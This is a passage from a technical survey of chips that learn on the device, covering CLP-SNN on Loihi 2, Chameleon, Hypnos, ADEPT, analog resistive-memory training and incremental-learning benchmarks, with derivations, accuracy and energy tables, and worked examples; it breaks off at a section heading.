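CLP-SNN, the network that Hajizada and colleagues built for Loihi 2, stores prototypes, which are reference vectors, each with a class label. A class can have several prototypes, perhaps one for open laptops and another for closed laptops. The network scales each input x and each prototype w to length 1, so their similarity y = w·x is the cosine of the angle between them and equals 1 when they point the same way.

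Each artificial neuron on Loihi 2 holds only its own similarity, so the network finds the largest by timing instead of comparing all the values directly, as an ordinary program would. A prototype's neuron starts at its similarity y, adds a constant β at every time step, and sends out a spike when the total reaches a threshold v, which happens at step (v − y)/β, rounded up. The first spike resets all the other neurons, and the network predicts the winning prototype's label.

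In one of the team's tests, β was about 0.024 and v was about 0.974. With these settings, a prototype with similarity 0.90 spikes at step 4 and one with 0.80 at step 8. One with 0.70 would not spike until step 12, but a separate novelty-detector neuron waits only 11 steps. If no prototype has spiked by then, which happens when every similarity is below 0.71, the network treats the input as new. An unused neuron then copies the input into its weights, and the host computer records the correct label for it.

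Rounding to whole steps creates ties. For example, a prototype with similarity 0.89 also spikes at step 4. When prototypes tie, the host takes a vote among their labels and breaks any remaining tie at random.

### Why the rule keeps prototypes near unit length

The similarities are comparable only if all prototypes have the same length. A prototype of length 1.2 would look 20% more similar to everything and would win inputs that belong to other classes. The full CLP-SNN rule keeps the length under control while it moves the winning prototype:

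w + a(rx − |r|wy)

Here a is the learning rate, and r is 1 for the winning prototype if the prediction was correct, −1 if it was wrong, and 0 for every other prototype.

The rule approximates an older one from an algorithm called Continually Learning Prototypes (CLP), which adds arx to the winner and divides the result by its length:

(w + arx) / |w + arx|

This division is awkward on Loihi 2, because no weight can change until the chip has added up the whole vector. If w and x both have length 1, the squared length of w + arx is 1 + 2ary + a². For small a, the length is therefore about 1 + ary, and dividing by it is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − ary. Dropping the terms in a² leaves

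w + ar(x − wy)

Updating each weight now requires only its own value, its own input and the neuron's y, a and r. The update is at right angles to w, since w·(x − wy) = y − y = 0. It turns the prototype towards the input after a correct prediction and away from it after a wrong one, without changing the prototype's length to first order.

The neglected terms and the rounding to 8-bit numbers still push the length away from 1 over many updates, so the rule must also pull it back. Let d be the squared length minus 1, and suppose the decay term is −akwy for some number k. Leaving out terms in a², one update changes d to

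(1 − 2aky)d + 2ay(r − k)

The derivation above gives k = r. With this value, a correct prediction multiplies d by 1 − 2ay, which shrinks it. A wrong prediction multiplies d by 1 + 2ay, so a prototype that is slightly too long gets longer with every mistake. Hajizada and colleagues therefore drop the sign of r from the decay term and use k = |r|, which is always 1 for the winner, so the factor is 1 − 2ay in both cases.

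The drawback is that a wrong prediction adds an extra term of −4ay, which shortens the prototype. With a = 0.1 and y = 0.8, a single mistake cuts its length from 1 to about 0.84. Its response to the same input falls from 0.80 to 0.64, compared with 0.76 under the exact CLP rule. Later correct predictions restore the length, but only if the prototype still wins. In this example, a second mistake immediately after the first would leave its length at 0.70 or less, too short to reach the 0.71 threshold on any training input, and it would stop learning. The team's longer test used a lower threshold, so a prototype could shrink further before this happened.

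So far the full rule runs only in simulation, because of software limits. On the chip, CLP-SNN writes each prototype once and never adjusts it. It stores each misclassified input as a new prototype. The derivation therefore applies to a future version, for which 8-bit arithmetic is a bigger problem than length. Once *a* is small, most weight changes are smaller than the smallest step an 8-bit weight can take, and the simulated network loses between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points of accuracy compared with full precision.

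### The OpenLORIS test

The team tested the chip on OpenLORIS, a collection of videos for robot object recognition that shows 121 objects in 40 categories. A frozen network, pretrained on ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs), turned each frame into 1,280 features. Each method processed every frame once, in the original order. The short test used one clip per category. The long test had 25 rounds of one clip per category, about 60,000 frames in total. No new category appears after the first round, so the long test mainly measures how well a method learns from new views of known categories. The team ran both tests with the categories in three random orders.

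| Method | Processor | Accuracy, 1 round | Accuracy, 25 rounds | Time per step | Energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP-SNN | Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
| CLP | Jetson CPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 0.54 ms | 3.52 mJ |
| CLP | Jetson GPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 1.39 ms | 9.15 mJ |
| One mean per class | Jetson CPU | 53.1% | 84.5% | 0.73 ms | 4.84 mJ |
| Replay | Jetson GPU | 55.1% | 90.8% | 2.41 ms | 17.04 mJ |
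| Streaming linear discriminant analysis | Jetson GPU | 54.8% | 96.2% | 2.15 ms | 20.17 mJ |

A step is one prediction followed by one update. The Jetson Orin Nano is a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices, with an ordinary processor (CPU) and a graphics processor (GPU). After one round, the methods are too close to rank because their results vary by two to three points between class orders. After 25 rounds, CLP-SNN performs about as well as replay, which keeps 800 old samples and mixes 50 of them into every update.

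Streaming linear discriminant analysis is clearly ahead. Hayes and Kanan (2019) adapted this older statistical method to the features of deep networks in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*. It stores the mean μ of each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. If Λ is the inverse of that matrix (with a small correction that keeps the inversion stable), the method picks the class with the highest score

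μ·Λx − ½ μ·Λμ

A difference in a feature that varies a lot within classes therefore adds little to the distance. Suppose one feature depends mostly on lighting and has a variance of 9, while another depends on shape and has a variance of 0.25. Class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (2, 2). The plain squared distance from an input at (3, 0) is 9 to A and 5 to B, so B is closer. After dividing each squared difference by the feature's variance, the distance is 1 to A and about 16 to B, so the method picks A. CLP-SNN has no such correction and needs extra prototypes to cover each class under different lighting.

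Both methods use the same frozen features, so at least 6.2 of CLP-SNN's 10 points of error come from its learning layer. But the more accurate method uses a covariance matrix, which has about 1.6 million entries for 1,280 features, and every new sample can change all of them. No local learning rule can update the whole matrix this way, so Loihi 2 runs CLP-SNN instead.

### How much of the saving comes from the chip

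CLP-SNN on Loihi 2 uses 341 times less energy than replay on the Jetson's GPU and is 7.3 times faster, but that comparison changes both the method and the hardware. Hajizada and colleagues also compare CLP-SNN with CLP, a nearly identical method, running on the Jetson. Loihi 2 then uses 183 times less energy than the GPU but is only 4.2 times faster. Compared with the Jetson's CPU, which suits such small updates better than the GPU does, Loihi 2 uses 70 times less energy and is 1.6 times faster.

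Loihi 2 processes every prototype slot, including the empty ones, so it performs more than six times as many operations per step as CLP does on the Jetson. It still uses less energy because it runs at about 0.15 watts, compared with about 6.5 for the Jetson. Its power is low because each core keeps its weights in memory right next to the logic that uses them. The Jetson totals also include the whole system's idle power. Counting only the energy above idle, the GPU uses about 90 times as much as the chip, and the CPU about 30 times as much.

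These savings are still large, but they cover only the learning step. In the experiments a GPU extracted the features, and the paper excludes the time and energy this took for every method. On the Jetson, an efficient 8-bit version of the extractor takes 2.4 ms and 6.7 mJ above idle per frame. Adding CLP's learning step brings the total to about 3.8 ms and 7.9 mJ. A learning step that used no time or energy would therefore cut the total time by 37% but the total energy by only 15%, or by only 5% with the full-precision extractor.

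The energy and accuracy figures in the first row of the table also come from networks of different sizes. The energy figure is for a network with slots for 300 prototypes, whereas the emulation of the chip needed about 1,300 to reach 90% in the long test. The number of operations grows in proportion to the number of slots. At the smaller network's density of about eight prototypes per core, 1,300 would take about 163 cores, and one Loihi 2 has 128. The larger network would need a denser layout or a second chip, and the step would probably use more than 0.05 mJ.

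These numbers are partly due to writing each prototype only once. At CLP's own similarity threshold, the write-once version is almost as accurate as CLP in the long test (92.8%), but it needs 3,673 prototypes, compared with CLP's 1,769. The team lowered the threshold to keep the network small, which accounts for most of the three points by which CLP-SNN is less accurate than CLP.

The measured time also excludes the label check on the host. For a robot in a kitchen, getting 60,000 correct labels would be the harder problem. If a label is wrong, the chip may store a prototype with the wrong class, and the deployed rule never weakens or removes it.

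### Actions from event cameras

*CLANE* (Hajizada, Neumeier and colleagues, 2026) puts the feature extractor on the chip as well. The system recognises human actions from an event camera, a sensor that reports only the pixels whose brightness changes. A frozen spiking network processes the stream, another layer counts the network's spikes over the whole clip, and a final one scales the vector of counts to length 1 as input to CLP-SNN. The extractor takes up 76 of the chip's 128 cores.

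The team trained the extractor on 38 kinds of action, then removed its output layer and had the chip learn 12 new kinds, one after another. With ten examples of each, the chip reached 70.4% accuracy. This figure covers only the 12 new actions, so the test doesn't show whether a product would keep the abilities it shipped with. On the same features, simply storing one mean per class scored 74.3%. Streaming linear discriminant analysis scored 85.3%, so about half of the chip's errors come from its learning layer.

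CLANE's energy figure covers everything from the camera's event data to the update, because the extractor also runs on the chip. One clip takes 4.79 ms and 3.78 mJ. Learning accounts for 0.24 ms and 0.12 mJ of this, or about 3% of the energy. The paper's main comparison is with a Jetson running a network that processes the clip frame by frame, which takes 80 ms and 427 mJ. A second network on the Jetson, which processes the whole clip at once, takes 9.0 ms but only 2.0 mJ, about half of what Loihi 2 uses, and is more accurate at 74.9%. For live video, this network would have to process overlapping stretches repeatedly, which takes extra time or computation. If a device can wait for a complete clip, the neuromorphic chip has no energy advantage in this comparison.

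The paper's energy figure for streaming linear discriminant analysis, 111 mJ per step on the Jetson, is probably too high because it includes inverting the covariance matrix for each sample. The later CLP-SNN paper updates the inverse directly, which cuts the update time on the GPU by 94%.

### Two hundred keywords at 9.5 microwatts

The Chameleon chip, which den Blanken and Frenkel (2025) present in *Chameleon*, has no special learning circuits for its prototypes beyond a small controller and converter. It averages the features of a few examples to get one prototype p per class, and assigns each input x to the nearest one. The squared distance is

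|x|² − 2p·x + |p|²

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype is the one with the smallest value of ½|p|² − p·x. An ordinary network layer with weights −p and a constant ½|p|² computes this value. To learn a class, the chip computes the weights and constant and adds them to its final layer, and normal inference then includes the new class. The additional logic takes up 0.5% of the chip's core area, compared with 25% on an earlier chip that computes features and learns from a few examples.

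In the keyword test by den Blanken and colleagues, the network started with 100 spoken words from its training. It then learned another 100 in ten sessions of ten words, with five recordings of each word. Afterwards it recognised 71.8% of recordings across all 200 words. Unlike CLANE's figure, this includes the original classes. The result is quite good for the size of the network, since a reference network about 96 times larger scored 4.4 points higher. The smaller network used 9.5 microwatts on average to process speech as it arrived.

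The chip saves power by using coarse 4-bit numbers, but its network scores 8.4 points lower than the full-precision version. Another computer converted the audio into a compact description of its frequencies before it reached the chip, so the 9.5 microwatts exclude the power used for that step. Den Blanken and Frenkel note elsewhere that the circuits for this step typically add 50–75% to the area of speech chips. Chameleon can take raw audio, but the published test of that used 12 classes and no learning.

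### What appending protects

Chameleon and the deployed version of CLP-SNN never change the extractor's weights or the old prototypes, so new training cannot overwrite shared weights, which is the usual cause of catastrophic forgetting. Updates are also easy to undo, because deleting a new entry restores the previous model exactly. The 200 keyword classes take up 6.4 kB, or 32 bytes each.

However, behaviour can change even when the weights do not. Suppose a pump monitor has a "worn" prototype at 0 degrees and a "healthy" one at 60 degrees, and a recording of a worn bearing lies at 20 degrees. The monitor correctly labels it "worn". It then adds a second "healthy" prototype at 35 degrees, for a healthy pump beside a noisy fan. The recording is now 15 degrees from a "healthy" prototype and 20 from the "worn" one, so the monitor labels the worn bearing "healthy".

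This is more likely when the new prototype corrects a mistake. CLP-SNN stores a misclassified input because the closest prototype belonged to another class, so the new prototype starts in that class's former region. Accuracy on old classes can also fall because there are more classes to confuse. When Chameleon learned 250 handwritten characters sequentially from ten examples each, its accuracy averaged 89.0% over the sequence but ended at 82.2%, although no old prototype had changed.

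Appending a prototype limits the damage because each input either keeps its old label or takes the new prototype's label. A new "worn" prototype can therefore cause false alarms, but it can't make the monitor miss a worn bearing that it used to catch. Only a new "healthy" prototype can do that, and it can't add false alarms. An owner who worries mainly about missed failures could let the monitor add "worn" prototypes by itself and send only "healthy" ones through an update gate. The gate would only have to compare each new prototype with the stored recordings of worn bearings, which takes one similarity calculation per recording.

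More accurate learning layers lack this property. The full CLP-SNN rule moves and shortens old prototypes. In streaming linear discriminant analysis, each class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, so a sample from one class can shift the boundary between two others. Hayes and Kanan expect this to cause at most gradual forgetting, but an update gate would still have to test every class after each update.

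### Changes that fixed features cannot follow

A frozen extractor works well as long as new conditions still produce distinguishable features. To measure how much accuracy is lost by freezing, Hayes and Kanan trained an extractor on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, froze it, and taught the final layer all 1,000 from a stream. Their score divides accuracy by that of a network trained offline on all the data, averaged over the stages of learning. A final layer trained with streaming linear discriminant analysis scored 0.752, and one trained offline on the same frozen features scored 0.853. About 0.15 of the shortfall from 1 therefore came from the features and 0.10 from the way the final layer learned.

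The gap was much smaller on CORe50, a set of videos of ten kinds of object. An extractor trained only on ImageNet scored 0.920 when the frames came in random order, and 0.976 after the researchers had also tuned it on 1,200 CORe50 frames. When the classes came one after another, the gap was 0.01. Both datasets consist of ordinary colour pictures, so the result is weak evidence about a device whose sensor starts to behave in a way not covered by the extractor's training data.

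Whether a device with a frozen extractor can adapt depends on the kind of change:

- It can add a new class from a few labelled examples, but only if the features separate it from the old ones. An action that looks very different from the 38 in CLANE's training may fail this condition, as the paper acknowledges.
- It can follow a familiar class under new lighting or noise by adding prototypes, at the cost of memory and possible captures from other classes.
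- A loose or ageing sensor can shift the features of every class at once. All the old prototypes are then out of date, and the device needs new labelled examples of each class, including rare faults.

Concept drift, such as the pump's move to the sterile filling line, leaves the features usable but makes some stored labels wrong. The deployed CLP-SNN cannot relabel an old "healthy" prototype, so it stores the same spectrum again as a new prototype labelled "replace". The two prototypes then spike at the same step, and the host picks one of their labels at random. Another mistake adds a second "replace" copy, and "replace" then wins the vote by two to one. The chip has to outvote each outdated prototype separately, and until then it will sometimes pass a bearing that the engineers want replaced.

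## Measurements on chips that train deeper layers

An ageing sensor can shift every feature, and retraining only the last layer may not be enough to correct for this. If it isn't, the device has to change the layers that compute the features, which usually takes gradient steps. Chips with a frozen feature extractor avoid most of that computation. *Clo-HDnn* (2025), which presents a continual-learning chip, lists gradient-based training first among the problems of existing designs.

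### Where the memory goes

Backpropagation, the standard way to train several layers, carries the output error back through the network one layer at a time. Each layer's inputs, called activations, have to stay in memory until the error reaches that layer.

Suppose a network has 1 million weights and computes 2 million activation values for each input. Running it with 8-bit numbers takes 1 MB for the weights, plus a buffer for the activations in use at any moment. Training usually takes 32-bit numbers, which occupy 4 bytes each:

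| What the device stores | Values | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 million | 4 MB |
| Gradients | 1 million | 4 MB |
| Optimiser state | 2 million | 8 MB |
| Activations | 2 million | 8 MB |
| Total | 6 million | 24 MB |

The optimiser state consists of two running averages that Adam, a popular refinement of the gradient step, keeps for every weight. One tracks the weight's gradient and the other tracks the gradient's square, and Adam uses both to set the size of each step.

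The activations in the table are for a single input. Training on a batch of 16 inputs takes 128 MB for activations and 144 MB in total. *ADEPT* (Dhingra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a real image network, MobileNet-V2, generates over 1 GB of activations for a batch of 16, even though it is small enough for phones. A device can train on one input at a time, but this makes its gradients noisier. If the activations don't fit on the chip, the device has to move them to external memory and back, which takes more time and energy than keeping them on the chip.

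### Fitting training into less memory

A device needs to keep activations only for the layers it trains. Suppose the designer trains layers with 100,000 weights and 100,000 activation values, uses plain gradient steps instead of Adam, and keeps the other 900,000 weights at 8 bits. The frozen weights take 0.9 MB, and the trained weights, their gradients and their activations take 0.4 MB each, for a total of 2.1 MB instead of 24 MB. The error still has to pass back through any frozen layers above the trained ones, but it can stop at the lowest trained layer.

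Recomputation saves memory but takes more time. If a network has 16 layers with 0.5 MB of activations each, the device can store every fourth layer's activations (2 MB) and recompute the other three in each group when the error reaches that group (another 1.5 MB). This reduces the memory needed for activations from 8 MB to 3.5 MB but requires roughly a third more computation.

Storing numbers at lower precision takes less memory, but small updates can be lost, as they were in the 8-bit simulation of CLP-SNN. An 8-bit weight that covers the range from −1 to 1 has steps of about 0.008. If each update is 0.001, rounding to the nearest step discards every update, so the weight never changes. Stochastic rounding instead changes the weight by a full step at random, about one time in eight, which is correct on average but adds noise.

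In 2022 Ji Lin and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined several of these techniques in *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory*. Their system trained an 8-bit image network on a microcontroller, updating only selected layers and parts of layers and rescaling the gradients to suit the 8-bit weights. At the time, engineers typically trained networks on powerful computers because training needed so much memory (Zewe, 2022).

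Which layers to train depends on what has changed, and *ADEPT* chooses them automatically. It divides a network into blocks and scores each one by dividing its sensitivity by the product of the energy and time needed to train it. Sensitivity is the size of a block's gradient relative to the size of its weights. For every batch, the method draws a random number k and trains the k highest-scoring blocks. In a network with six blocks, the highest-scoring block therefore learns from every batch and the lowest-scoring one from about one in six.

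*ADEPT* can also make some updates smaller through low-rank adaptation, which freezes a layer's weights and learns a correction that is the product of two much smaller sets of numbers. For a layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, it learns 40,960 numbers instead of updating about 2.4 million weights. This reduces the number of gradients but not the number of activations, so it helps in the later blocks of an image network, which have many weights and small images, but hardly at all in the early blocks, where the images are large.

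Dhingra and colleagues tested the method on an 18-layer image network. On images corrupted with effects such as frost and fog, the network scored 47.6% before retraining and 75.5% after it. A method that trains only the last few layers, with simplified gradients, scored 69.8%. The gap between the two methods was smaller when the images were clean but the classes were new. It was about a quarter of a point on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 3.3 points on ImageNet. In these tests, corrupted images made the early layers more sensitive, while new classes mainly affected the later ones. Data from a loose sensor probably resemble the corrupted images more than the new classes, so the case for training deeper layers is strongest when the features computed by fixed layers no longer suit the input.

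*ADEPT* reduced energy multiplied by time by a factor of up to 8.1 compared with a method that updates every layer. If both fell equally, each fell by a factor of about 2.8. The hardware results come from a simulator, and training took 100 passes over the data, in batches of 128 labelled images for this network. A device in the field would have to collect and store those labelled images before training.

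In a further test, the network adapted to frost, then snow, then fog, and scored 80.8%, 86.8% and 83.9% on them respectively, each measured just after that stage. When it kept the ranking of blocks from frost, it scored 83.9% on snow and 80.2% on fog. The method can therefore adapt as conditions change, but these scores don't show whether the network could still handle frost after learning fog.

### Leaving the heavier training to a charger

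Wearables have little power and memory during the day, but many are plugged in at night. *Hypnos* (Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel, 2026) therefore splits learning between the device and a smart charger. During the day, the device runs a frozen network and learns prototypes. At night, the charger retrains the network's deeper layers with gradient steps and writes the new weights back to the device.

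The daytime update makes each prototype the average of all examples of its class so far. After 1,000 examples, the prototype moves only 0.1% of the way towards each new one. This shrinking step suits a fixed target but is too slow to follow a drifting one, so adaptation to later drift depends mostly on updates made while the device charges.

The device saves compressed features instead of pictures for the night's training. It cuts the features at each point of the image into 16 pieces, compares each piece with a stored list of 256 typical ones, and keeps only the number of the closest match. This reduces an example from 31.3 kB to 784 bytes, which is 40 times smaller than storing the features as 32-bit numbers and about 10 times smaller than storing them as 8-bit numbers. The charger holds 7,000 examples in 5.48 MB and needs about 10 MB in total to train.

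The team tested the system on CORe50, the object videos that Hayes and Kanan also used, but treated each of the 50 objects as a separate class. The first batch contained ten short videos, and each of the next 390 contained one video of one object. The system reached 78.6% accuracy, 3.4 points above the best earlier low-power system at a similar speed. A version with more precise activations reached 81.6%. The team ran the 78.6% version on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can rewire for prototypes. The final chip has not been built, so its area and power figures are estimates from design software.

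The device takes 7.79 seconds to process one image, so a video of 300 frames takes 39 minutes. Its estimated power is only 33.3 milliwatts, but because each image takes so long, this adds up to 0.26 joules per image. The Jetson in the OpenLORIS tests used about 0.008 joules above idle to extract features and learn from a frame, although with a different network and dataset.

The earlier system in the comparison does all its training on the device and runs on VEGA, a research chip. *RISC-V-Based VEGA Brings Continual Learning to TinyML* (Halfacree, 2021) reported that VEGA was 65 times as fast as a common microcontroller on the same work. One configuration of the system takes 8.4 seconds per image and reads its 98.3 MB of stored examples from external memory. Another learns 107 times faster than Hypnos but is 11.4 points less accurate. A designer who needs speed might reasonably prefer the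 second configuration.

The charger also makes safety checks easier because it has wall power and time to test new weights. Guedes and colleagues list three steps for the night: fetch the day's examples and current weights, retrain, and write the result back. They do not list a test, but an update gate would fit between retraining and writing back, and the device could keep its old weights if the new ones failed. The gate would not cover the prototype updates that the device makes during the day.

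### Weights held as conductances

Digital chips spend much of their time and energy moving weights between memory and processor. Analog memory avoids this by computing where it stores the weights. Each weight is stored as a device's conductance G, a measure of how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, a voltage V drives a current GV through the device. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents from all devices on a shared wire add up, which gives the weighted sum that a network layer needs. If two devices have conductances of 20 and 50 microsiemens and receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the wire carries 2 + 10 = 12 microamperes.

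A grid of such devices, called a crossbar, computes one sum per column, all at once. Conductances can't be negative, so designers represent a weight as the difference between two of them. If the chip applies the errors to the columns and measures the rows, the same grid carries the errors back to the previous layer.

The chip changes a weight by applying voltage pulses to the device that stores it. The gradient for each weight is an input multiplied by an error, and a crossbar can compute this product through overlapping pulses. The chip sends random pulses along each row at a rate set by the input and along each column at a rate set by the error. One pulse is too weak to change a device, but a row pulse and a column pulse arriving together can. If a row pulses half the time and a column a quarter of the time, their pulses overlap one time in eight on average, which is the product of the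 two rates. Every device in the crossbar can update at once, so the update time does not grow with the size of the crossbar.

### Device faults that affect learning

Unlike digital weights, which normally keep the value the learning rule sets, analog weights may change afterward. Digital memory also has faults, including bits that flip temporarily.

In many devices, as the conductance rises, a pulse that raises it has less effect and a pulse that lowers it has more. Suppose a conductance g ranges from 0 to 1, an upward pulse adds 0.02(1 − g), and a downward pulse removes 0.02g. A device at 0.9 gains 0.002 from an upward pulse and loses about 0.018 from a downward one. After 50 pulses in each direction, alternating, a digital weight would be back at 0.9, but this one would be at about 0.55. The noise in ordinary training can therefore erase what a weight has learned, even when no new task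 arrives. The effect resembles the leakage term in adaptive control, except that the device, not the designer, sets its strength. Some training methods compensate with a second array, which takes extra space.

Analog devices also have few distinct levels. *On-Chip Training and Inference using Analog CMO/HfOx ReRAM Artificial Synapses* (Falcone, Clerico et al., 2025) reports more than 32 levels for a resistive memory made from two layers of metal oxide. With 32 levels between −1 and 1, one step is about 0.065, so an update of 0.001 is far too small to write. The chip can add up such updates in a precise memory and write a step once the total is large enough. A French team took a similar approach on a fabricated array of 18,432 devices, according to a report in EEJournal. Some devices act as capacitors that hold the precise weights, and others hold rougher copies for inference, which the chip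 rewrites periodically.

Setting a resistive memory device to even a single conductance level is hard. In *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured devices with conductances from 10 to 80 microsiemens. Setting a device to within 1 microsiemens of its target took about 50 rounds of writing and checking on average.

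After writing, the conductance can drift and become noisier. The devices tested by Lin and colleagues stayed stable for a million seconds, or about 12 days. For longer periods, engineers often rely on models. In *Inference with Analog CMO-ReRAM Statistical Model*, part of the documentation for IBM's simulation toolkit aihwkit, read noise depends on the logarithm of the time since writing. If the noise grows in proportion to that logarithm, more than half of the growth between one second and ten years occurs on the first day. An update gate that tests new weights immediately would then test them when the noise is lowest, so a second test a day later would be worthwhile.

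Finally, writing wears the devices out. One write a second is 31.5 million writes a year. Zyarah and Kudithipudi (2026), in *M2RU*, put the endurance of such devices at between a million and a trillion writes, a range so wide that it can mean failure within two weeks or no practical limit:

| Writes a device can survive | Lifetime at one write a second |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 days |
| 1 billion | 32 years |
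| 1 trillion | 32,000 years |

Lin and colleagues cycled a device 30,000 times and found it still reliable. The true limit may be much higher, but at one cycle a second, 30,000 cycles take only about eight hours. Updating only at night doesn't necessarily solve the problem of wear, because one night's training can contain thousands of writes. At the *ADEPT* settings of 100 passes in batches of 128, training on 25,000 images would update the top block about 19,500 times. A device that survives a million writes would last about 51 such nights. The *ADEPT* score includes energy and time but not wear.

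### What exists as hardware

Claims about analog learning chips can be based partly on measurements of real devices and partly on simulations of a whole network. The three main works differ in how much of the system was physically built.

| Work | Fabricated | Simulated | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcone and colleagues | Resistive devices with transistors in an array | Inference on a 64 × 64 array | Unnamed datasets |
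| Zyarah and Kudithipudi | Nothing | The whole learning chip | Shuffled handwritten digits; small colour photographs |
| Lin and colleagues | A 128 × 128 array | Larger networks for the speaker and image tasks | Faces on the array; speakers and artistic styles in simulation |

Falcone and colleagues aim to train and run a network on the same analog technology. Most earlier analog chips only ran networks that engineers had trained digitally, and training demands more of the devices than running does. The team reports low programming noise and training accuracy close to software's. In simulation, the error in the weighted sums was 20 times lower than with the best earlier devices one second after programming, but only 3 times lower after ten simulated years. The researchers do not say in their conference abstract whether the training ran on the devices or in simulation, so the abstract is better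 evidence for the devices than for a working chip that learns.

*M2RU* is a design for a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and feeds its earlier results back in. It trains the network by direct feedback alignment, which multiplies the output error by a fixed set of random numbers and sends the result straight to the hidden layer. Backpropagation instead carries the error to a hidden layer through the same weights that carried the signal forward, so an analog chip has to read its arrays backwards.

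A network with two weights shows why direct feedback alignment can work. Its output is vwx, where x is the input, w the hidden weight and v the output weight. In this example, x and the correct output are both 1, e is the output minus 1, and η is the learning rate. Backpropagation would change w by −ηev, while direct feedback alignment changes it by −ηeb, where b is a random but fixed number, here 1. Both methods change v by −ηew. If w starts at 0.1 and v at −0.5, b and v have opposite signs, so direct feedback alignment initially moves w in the opposite direction from backpropagation. With small steps, the output falls from −0.05 to about −0.20. But v also rises, faster as w grows, until it is positive like b, and the output reaches 1.

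The early fall matters for safety because a device that stays in use during training may get worse before it gets better. Training an analog array changes the weights the device is using, so keeping the old version in service during training requires a second array.

In a simulation with 10% random variation in the devices, *M2RU* learned a series of tasks in which the same handwritten digits appeared with their pixels shuffled in different ways. Its average accuracy after the last task was 4.9 percentage points below the software version's with 100 hidden units, and 2.5 points below with 256. The photograph task is a weaker test of the design because a pretrained network in software extracted the features.

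Much of the protection against forgetting comes from replaying old examples. The simulated chip stores 1,875 digits per task at 4 bits per pixel, or about 0.7 MB. The network with 100 units has 13,800 weights. A chip like this therefore needs far more memory for old examples than for the network, and the memory that holds the examples is digital.

Zyarah and Kudithipudi estimate that the chip could learn for 12.2 years at one update per millisecond, if each device survives a billion writes. But at that rate a billion updates take 11.6 days, so the estimate holds only if the average device changes in about one update in 385. The design skips the smaller gradients but still applies about 43% of all gradients, so most of the reduction must come from something else, perhaps inputs that are often zero. The team notes that the lifetime depends on the inputs, and a sensor with busier signals could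 wear the chip out much sooner. If the devices survived only a million writes, the same calculation would give four and a half days.

Lin and colleagues avoid these problems by keeping the analog weights fixed. They write a pretrained network into the array once and learn a low-rank correction in ordinary digital memory beside it. On the fabricated array, the system learned to recognise a few faces from a standard set of portraits, then unlearned one person and learned a new one. It unlearned a person by taking gradient steps that raised the error on that person's pictures, and it replayed old examples while learning the new person.

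For faces, digital updates on an analog chip used 70 to 93 times less energy for writing than reprogramming every analog weight. They were also more accurate, because repeated analog writes accumulate errors. These results are good evidence for digital updates, but they weaken the case for training in analog memory.

Because the correction is separate from the frozen weights, the device can undo any update exactly by restoring an earlier correction. But the frozen weights still contain information learned about the deleted person, so removing the correction would restore the ability to recognise that face. The team therefore calls its unlearning approximate and does not claim certified removal. After unlearning, the deleted person's features also overlapped with another person's. A door lock would need a separate test for this, because it should reject a deleted user and not mistake them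 for someone who is still allowed in.

### Mortal computation

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton discussed a more radical use of analog hardware. Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so the same weights work on any copy of the machine. Hinton suggested giving up this separation to save energy and manufacturing cost. Each device would learn to use its own irregular components, and its weights would be useless on any other device. He called this "mortal computation" because what a device has learned is lost when its hardware fails.

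For example, suppose a pump monitor subtracts one sensor's reading from another's. The right weights are 1 and −1, but on device A the first connection is 10% too strong and the second 10% too weak. A learns stored weights of about 0.91 and −1.11, which cancel its faults. Device B has the opposite faults. If both sensors read 10, the answer should be 0. With the plain weights 1 and −1, B gives −2. With the weights copied from A, it gives about −4, about twice the error, because A's corrections add to B's faults.

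This makes a backup less useful, because weights read out of a broken device won't work properly in its replacement. Hinton proposes distillation instead, in which a new device learns to imitate the old one's outputs. Distillation transfers behaviour only approximately, and mainly for the inputs used in the transfer, so the new device needs its own safety tests.

It also prevents a manufacturer from testing one unit on behalf of many. A test of the model on one digital monitor applies to ten thousand others with identical weights and arithmetic, apart from hardware defects, but if each analog monitor has learned its own weights, the manufacturer can only test a sample. Testing 299 random units without a failure would give 95% confidence that no more than 1% of all units are faulty, which could still mean 100 faulty monitors in ten thousand. The result would also go out of date as the units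 kept learning or their conductances drifted. Each device would need to test itself, for instance with the stored recordings of failing bearings.

This does not apply to every chip that learns. CLP-SNN, Chameleon and Hypnos store digital weights, which engineers can copy exactly and test on another unit. The hybrid from Lin and colleagues is an intermediate case. Its correction is digital, but if a device learns it while using its own analog array, the correction may also compensate for that array's errors and work less well with another array. Hinton's proposal is an argument about future hardware, and these experiments did not measure how much accuracy learned weights lose when they are moved from one analog chip to another.

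## Experiments on keeping old knowledge while learning new

A chip that retrains shared weights needs a way to protect what those weights already do. Researchers compare methods for this mostly in software, where they can test a dozen of them on the same stream of data and repeat the test with the data in many random orders.

### Ten digits, three problems

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, sort these experiments into three settings and run all of them on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They divide the ten digits into five pairs and train a network on one pair at a time. Suppose the pairs are 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on. The settings differ in what the network has to do afterwards:

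- Task-incremental: the network receives the image together with the pair it came from, and only has to choose between two digits.
- Domain-incremental: the network receives only the image and answers a question that is the same for every pair, such as whether the digit is even or odd.
- Class-incremental: the network receives only the image and has to name the digit out of all ten.

A pump monitor's learning problem is task-incremental if the monitor reads the operating mode from the pump's controller, domain-incremental if it has to separate healthy from worn bearings as the seasons change, and class-incremental if it has to learn new kinds of fault.

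With no protection against forgetting, the network scored 84.3%, 60.1% and 19.9% in the three settings. The last figure is about what a network would get if it recognised the final pair of digits perfectly and none of the earlier ones. When trained on all the digits together, the same network scored at least 98% in every setting, so it had enough capacity and the lower scores came from the order of the data.

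### Average accuracy and forgetting

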